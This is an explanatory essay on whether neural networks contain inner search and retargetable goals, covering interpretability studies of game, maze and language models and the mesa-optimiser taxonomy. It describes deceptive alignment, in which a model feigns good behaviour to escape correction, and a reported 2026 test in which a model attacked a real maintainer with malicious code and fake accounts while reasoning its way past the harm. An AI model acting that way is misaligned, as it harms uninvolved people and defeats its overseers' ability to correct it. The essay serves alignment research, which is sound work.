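*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the planning procedure of a DRC network from its weights. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent planned movements. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

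The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, preferring straight lines to turns.
3. Where a path hits a wall, the number becomes negative. The same weights carry the negative value back along the path and erase the dead end, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains, which approximates an argmax.

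Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers found cases in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative number, and made that number positive. This kept the plan from fading in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for moves coming up soon. In the second, they cut the links between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, which left both routes active. So the network compares alternatives, and the strength of a path acts as its score.

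This score differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, because a path's strength doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

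Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist, since this network has both an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs from its training reward. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which this network has only in part. The preference for routes that reach a target shows up in the path channels, but the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search. To remove the preference for short routes, designers would have to change how paths grow, because no single number sets it.

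The destination should be easier to change, because some channels mark where the targets are. Marking a different square might well send a box there. But there is no obvious way to specify a goal such as "keep the boxes apart" by marking a square. The search can take new target positions, the kind of goal that varied during training. Wentworth's general-purpose search would accept a much wider range of goals.

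The researchers improved the search without changing its goal. The network had trained on 10-by-10 grids, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. It could not solve one type of zigzag level on any grid larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could help with bigger levels but sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop.

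These results count against the view that training never favours inner search. The network had developed the suppression between directions after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps, and four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar mechanisms. But sceptics had already accepted that a network trained on random mazes might search, and Sokoban is similar, with 900,000 training levels and few shortcuts to memorise. The account also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

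### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. The experiments mostly concern the network alone, which suggests a move after a single pass through 15 layers. The network is trained to reproduce the results of tree searches, so it is an example of amortised optimisation. It might have learned only to recognise patterns.

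*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers replaced the network's activations on a single square with those from a slightly altered board on which the solution was less attractive.

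Doing this in layer 10 to the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to that of the first. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, but cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

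Millidge had thought that a direct optimiser would be hard to fit into a single pass. Leela does some look-ahead in a single pass, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good solutions that the network rates about equally, giving each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the activations for the first move of one line made the network more likely to choose the other. Disturbing those for a later move of that line often had the same effect, as one would expect if the network weighs the lines by where they lead.

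Cruz also found that the look-ahead weakens with distance and nears its limit at the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Different parts of the network handle positions that lead to checkmate and positions that don't. Cruz concedes that all this could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the network's computation into simpler pathways and reported that it reasons about several things in parallel. The evidence for comparison in chess is therefore suggestive, but nobody has described the procedure step by step as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban.

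### Heuristics that overrule the look-ahead

A network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output was a different move. The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. A probe could still decode the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

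The correct move in a forgotten puzzle usually leads to a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a learned preference for safety that builds up in the last layers. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

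The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that produces Leela's training data gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it is useful. The last layer raises the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268 in a tournament between layers, so designers can't remove it without weakening the network's play.

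Retargeting a search may therefore not change what the system does. If someone redirected Leela's look-ahead towards a new goal, the last layers might still replace its choices with moves that are safe by the standards of ordinary chess. Even a correct scorer inside the network may have no influence on its moves. Leela's second output estimates who will win, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose. But the network picks its move without rating the positions that would follow. The full engine rates them and, given enough search, finds the correct moves.

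The result also complicates the sceptics' view. Leela combines look-ahead with habits, the kind of mixture Millidge expected, and either may decide a given move. Sandmann and colleagues intervened on only one version of the network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several. Their intervention changed the weight of one preference but didn't replace the aim of winning at chess.

### A maze network that one number can redirect

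The clearest success in redirecting a network is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised. The network has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time.

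The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that track where the cheese is. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. If the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. They then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a position they chose, to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze.

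To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to every square in turn. They calculated the probability that it would take each correct step, averaged over the path. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The mouse has to get every step right to follow the path without a detour, so at 0.647 per step it would follow a ten-step path exactly only about 1% of the time, and at 0.695 about 3%.

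Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to reach. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. They could also weaken the mouse's pursuit of cheese by subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations, but adding the same difference didn't strengthen it.

Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations retargetable, and they are, in the sense that the network can use its maze-solving ability to reach a place someone else has chosen. But the experiments don't show that it searches. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares and no alternative routes to compare. The network could be following a heuristic that takes a location as input and moves the mouse towards it. The straight-line distance to the cheese also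 helps predict whether the mouse will go there, even after accounting for the number of steps. That looks more like an attraction triggered by nearby cheese than the result of comparing plans.

The edit may also change the network's representation of the maze rather than its goal. Someone who is told that their keys are in the kitchen will go there, but they still want their keys. The distinction may not matter for a small network that only goes to the cheese. It matters for a capable agent, which would discover that its target is not there and resume the search. The results fit Turner's shard theory better than the idea of a single replaceable objective, since the network has at least two attractions and their strength depends on the situation.

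*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to changing a score. Its agent learns to reach a given goal and is drawn to places whose internal representation resembles the goal's, even when a shorter path leads straight there. When the researchers gave one patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into it on its way to the goal. Similarity to the goal therefore works like a score that people can edit. But an agent can move towards higher similarity one step at a time, so this isn't evidence of a search either.

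### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models produce text one token at a time, and a rhyming couplet is a simple test of whether they look further ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses the rhyme word for a line before writing the line. They found signs of the planned word at the line break, before the second line began, in only about half of the poems they examined.

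Later studies suggest that this depends on the size of the model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for information about the coming rhyme at the line break. In two families of open models, Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest member clearly had more of this information at the line break than at later positions. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment on small models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Intervening at that point almost always changed the next token, but the effect disappeared by the end of the line. These models seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

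*What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning even in its smallest models, though weaker ones. The studies' results differ partly because they examine different positions in the text. In *What's the plan?*, interventions on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, while interventions at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The line break is the better test of planning. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so changing how the model represents that word may change the rhyme even if the model doesn't select a rhyme until the end of the second line.

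Replacing one planned rhyme with another looks like retargeting on a very small scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether the rest of the line changes too. A poet who decides to end a line with "moon" instead of "star" will usually choose different words leading up to it. In models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the relevant activations could switch the rhyme but did little to change the words before it. The altered models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words of the original line as after the words they had written themselves. When an unaltered model was given the altered model's line without its last word, it still supplied the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

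Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar planning sites in computer code and cooking, but the small models it studied had no distinct internal features for either subject that its method could use. The paper suggests that rhymes have such features because poems and nursery rhymes are common in training data, and warns that models might plan in other areas in ways the method can't detect.

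Other researchers have begun to look for longer plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to decode a language model's whole route across a grid from its activations, both before and after it reasons in writing. The decoder must predict all the steps at once, which makes it harder for it to do the planning itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes another problem with such tests. The researchers first looked for a representation of where a rejected path would have ended. They then noticed that in all 300 trial problems the answer matched the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a model could have found the answer without working out any path, and they chose a different target.

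The language-model results support the view that larger models look ahead a few words, but they don't identify a score that a model uses to compare possible lines. The test on the words before the rhyme is the most relevant to retargeting, since a planner with a new goal should also take different steps to reach it. The models tested did not clearly pass, but they are far smaller than today's strongest systems, which do much of their planning in long written reasoning.

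## Which objective does training attach to behaviour?

The mouse in the maze experiments learned to head for the top right corner as well as for the cheese, because nothing in its training separated the two aims. Training rewards behaviour, and several inner objectives can produce the same behaviour until the situation changes.

The 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimisers is the standard account of this problem. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser, and the objective by which it selects networks the base objective. For a network that runs its own search, they relate the two objectives as follows:

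θ* = argmax over θ of expected O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = argmax over π of expected O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ is the network's parameters, π_θ is its behaviour, O_base is the base objective and O_mesa is the mesa-objective. Training never compares the two objectives directly. The network is robustly aligned if they agree in new situations as well as in training, and pseudo-aligned if they agree only in training. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Only testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects would show which it had learned.

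### When an inner search is worthwhile

Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain why varied tasks might favour inner search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare the network for N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search that supplies x bits whenever the network uses it costs f(x) of the total. Each situation then gets

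(P − f(x))/N + x

Training must divide its tuning among all the situations, while a learned search is fully available in each. Suppose training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization available, and developing an x-bit search uses f(x) = x² of them. With two kinds of situation, tuning alone supplies 5,000 bits for each, and search adds almost nothing. With 100 kinds, tuning alone supplies 100 bits for each, but including a 50-bit search raises that to 125. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone supplies 10 bits for each, while putting everything into search supplies 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The Sokoban network, which developed a search after training on many different levels, fits the prediction that varied situations favour search.

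They also expect memory to make search more likely, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to search. Tasks that involve predicting people may help too, since people plan and the network could reuse what it learns about planning. A penalty on computing time should discourage search, and so should a search that programmers have already built into the system. Training may also fail to produce a useful search if it improves the network in small steps and a partly formed search doesn't improve performance.

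### Learning a stand-in

The simplest kind of pseudo-alignment is proxy alignment, in which the network pursues something that was correlated with the base objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot, whose mesa-objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, cleans well until it finds that it can vacuum the soil in a potted plant instead.

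Training can favour proxy objectives because they take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, and disliking pain is much quicker. A penalty on computing time therefore helps by discouraging inner search, but it also favours proxies in any search that does develop. Many more objectives also fit the training data than stay correct outside it, so some of the wrong ones are likely to be simpler than the right one.

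### An inexact copy

In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is a copy of the base objective with small errors, because the network cannot represent the original exactly. How much this matters depends on which plans the network considers. If the copy is never wrong by more than ε on any of them, then

O_base(chosen) ≥ O_mesa(chosen) − ε ≥ O_mesa(best) − ε ≥ O_base(best) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the network chose the plan with the highest O_mesa. The chosen plan therefore scores at most 2ε below the best plan on the base objective. Suppose a cleaning robot's copy has no way to represent damage to varnish.

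| Plan | Base objective | Inner copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 8 | 8.5 |
| Mop | 9 | 8 |
| Steam-clean | −40 | 15 |

In training, the robot can only sweep or mop. Its learned copy of the objective is wrong by at most 1 point, so the robot can lose at most 2 points, and it loses 1 by choosing to sweep. When its owner buys a steam cleaner, the largest error rises to 55 points, and the robot uses the cleaner and strips the varnish. A less thorough planner that never considered the new machine would have kept sweeping.

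More ability does not always make approximate alignment worse, because a larger network could hold a more accurate copy of the objective that includes varnish, and would then benefit from searching harder. However, Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to be more likely to develop an inner search.

### Good behaviour that depends on bad optimising

In suboptimality alignment, the mesa-objective is wrong and the network behaves well only because it pursues that objective badly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff that exists. It cleans because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Unlike the planners in the earlier robot experiments, this robot is useful because of a false prediction, and it has no reason to clean once its world model is accurate enough to predict that the dirt only moves elsewhere.

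A limited search can have the same effect. Suppose a network has a simple strategy worth 5 by its mesa-objective and 10 by the base objective. It could also use a complicated strategy worth 20 by its mesa-objective and −30 by the base objective, but only one in 10,000 of the plans it might think of uses that strategy. If it draws k plans at random for each task and can always fall back on the simple strategy, its average result by the base objective is

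10 − 40 × (1 − 0.9999^k)

| Plans considered per task | Chance of finding the complicated strategy | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.96 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −15.3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −30.0 |

A test of 100 tasks, with ten plans per task, would have about a 90% chance of revealing nothing wrong. A developer might then give the network more computing time and turn a useful system into a harmful one without changing its objective. Limiting the search would keep the behaviour acceptable but would also prevent the system from improving.

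### Behaving well to avoid correction

Deceptive alignment is a kind of pseudo-alignment that requires a capable network. The network has an objective other than the base objective, but pursues the base objective during training so that training will not change its own. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent's objective is to reach corner B of a grid, while its designers want it to reach corner A. It will run five times, and the designers can correct it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

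This works only if the agent cares about later runs, understands what training selects for, and expects the threat of correction to end. If it succeeds, its behaviour creates little training pressure to change the mesa-objective, which may then become fixed. A less capable agent with the same objective would go to B in the first run, and training would correct it. In suboptimality alignment, by contrast, greater capability exposes the wrong objective instead of hiding it.

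### Objections to the definition

All these categories assume that the network searches using an explicitly represented objective. Demski complained that this excludes controllers. It may also exclude people, although Hubinger and colleagues use people as their example of mesa-optimisers produced by evolution. A person plans, but presumably no part of the brain holds a function that the person tries to maximise. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

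One critic doubted that the mesa-objective was the right thing to look for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that it can be useful to describe a tree as trying to soak up sunlight, whether or not anything inside it represents that aim. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred in this way the behavioural objective. They expect the mesa-objective to be a better guide in new situations, because the network uses it to compute its actions. The critic replied that a planner also needs a world model. If that model fails in a new situation, knowing the planner's objective may not help predict what the planner does.

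A defender accepted this but thought it showed why the system's internals matter. If we know that a planner uses an objective and a model, we can predict that its behaviour will stop fitting the objective where the model is inaccurate. We can't predict when this will happen if we know only that the planner usually behaves as if it had that objective. The defender was unsure how to classify a game-playing network that predicts the total reward after each possible move and takes the move with the highest prediction. This is an argmax over an explicit score, but it involves hardly any search.

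The most practical objection is that a system can learn the wrong goal without inner search. For example, a small network might be trained to open chests in a game where keys are scarce. Going to the nearest key is a good rule there, so the network may learn it without comparing any plans. If the next game has ten keys and three chests, the network may keep collecting keys after it has enough to open every chest. Some researchers therefore prefer to study any case in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its apparent goal does not, whatever the mechanism.

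### Demski's proposal for a formal theory

In 2021 Demski argued in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that most work on inner alignment was too informal, and proposed studying it in idealised learners first. A simple case is a Bayesian learner, which weights each hypothesis by how well it has predicted the data. One hypothesis might describe an agent that predicts honestly for 1,000 rounds and then gives a false prediction to get something it wants. If an honest hypothesis starts with the same weight and makes the same predictions for those 1,000 rounds, the two still have equal weight when the false prediction arrives.

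A possible safeguard is for the learner to act only when all hypotheses above some minimum weight agree, and otherwise to ask a person. The first false prediction would then prompt a question, and the answer would eliminate the dishonest hypothesis. But the learner might ask a great many questions, and the safeguard works only if an honest hypothesis is among those it considers. A theory of this kind does not need to settle whether a network contains a search, but its idealised learner is very different from a network trained by gradient descent.

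### The coin, the wall and two learned goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Agents failed in similar ways in mazes and in a game with keys and chests.

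The agent's two learned outputs were an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The experiments suggested that the two had learned different goals, even though the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. The critic seemed to assign high value to being near the wall at the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, where the wall is on the right. If the wall were on the left, the critic would assign higher value to positions further left, but the actor would still move right.

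After training, only the actor chooses moves. Examining the critic would give the wrong answer about what the agent was pursuing, and replacing the critic would not change what the agent did. The chess network Leela showed a similar split between its estimate of who would win and its choice of move. Neither result requires a mesa-optimiser with a hidden goal. Training can produce a network with sound evaluations and poor choices if nothing makes the choices depend on the evaluations.

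### A model that called its attack harmful

A much larger system has since shown a similar gap. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer during one of these tests in July 2026, when its task was to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

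Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. In some runs they then let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it directly about the situation.

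With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually wrote that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

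### Was the judgement disconnected from the choice?

Mythos 5 may have had a sound judgement that it did not use when choosing its actions, as with the critic in CoinRun. The clarifications changed its answers but not its attack rate. However, across the models, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a direct question may instead have prompted a judgement that the model had not made while working.

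Mythos 5's response to the ban complicates this reading. The same notes could change its behaviour when they contained an order, so its choice took some account of what it read. The facts about who would suffer influenced it much less than the order did, even though those facts should have made the order unnecessary.

The plan may also have influenced the judgement, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was a simulated character, most commonly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers have such a file. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument for the conclusion that the target was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared.

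They also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. Another model judged that what Mythos 5 had observed was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of those runs, made no difference in six, and supported a link in one. The change in Mythos 5's answers therefore does not look like ordinary learning. If a model's judgement shifts to suit its plan, that judgement can't restrain the plan, however well the model answers questions before it starts.

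One less dramatic explanation is that Mythos 5 correctly predicted the harm but gave it little weight, as a driver may know that speeding is dangerous and speed anyway. But according to one of the clarifications, the attack would not lead to the hidden data, so there was no obvious benefit to weigh against the harm. The summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 may partly have been carrying out a plan it found in its own notes. The ban may have worked because it directly contradicted that plan.

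Mythos 5 might also have ignored the harm because it knew it was in a simulation. In just 9% of these runs, it considered whether its tool results were simulated, so this knowledge probably explains little of the result. The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, not its activations, so their evidence cannot show whether an internal representation of harm was active when Mythos 5 chose to attack.

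Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning whose conclusions help to complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports them. If so, training on task success could attach the wrong standard to beliefs as well as to actions. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had no details of the training. They also suggest that training in good conduct may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

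In other related incidents, Anthropic found that Claude models were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task and tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. UK AISI found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce misleading outputs about its own reasoning. This is a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its reports, rather than between its stated values and its actions.

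### Restraint that depends on obstacles

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They examined the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
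| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same record for different reasons. GPT-5.5 resembles a suboptimality-aligned system, whose good behaviour depends on what it cannot do. Nobody has identified a mesa-objective inside it, so this is only an analogy. If it holds, a more capable model with similar aims should attack more often. Attack rates did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

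Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.
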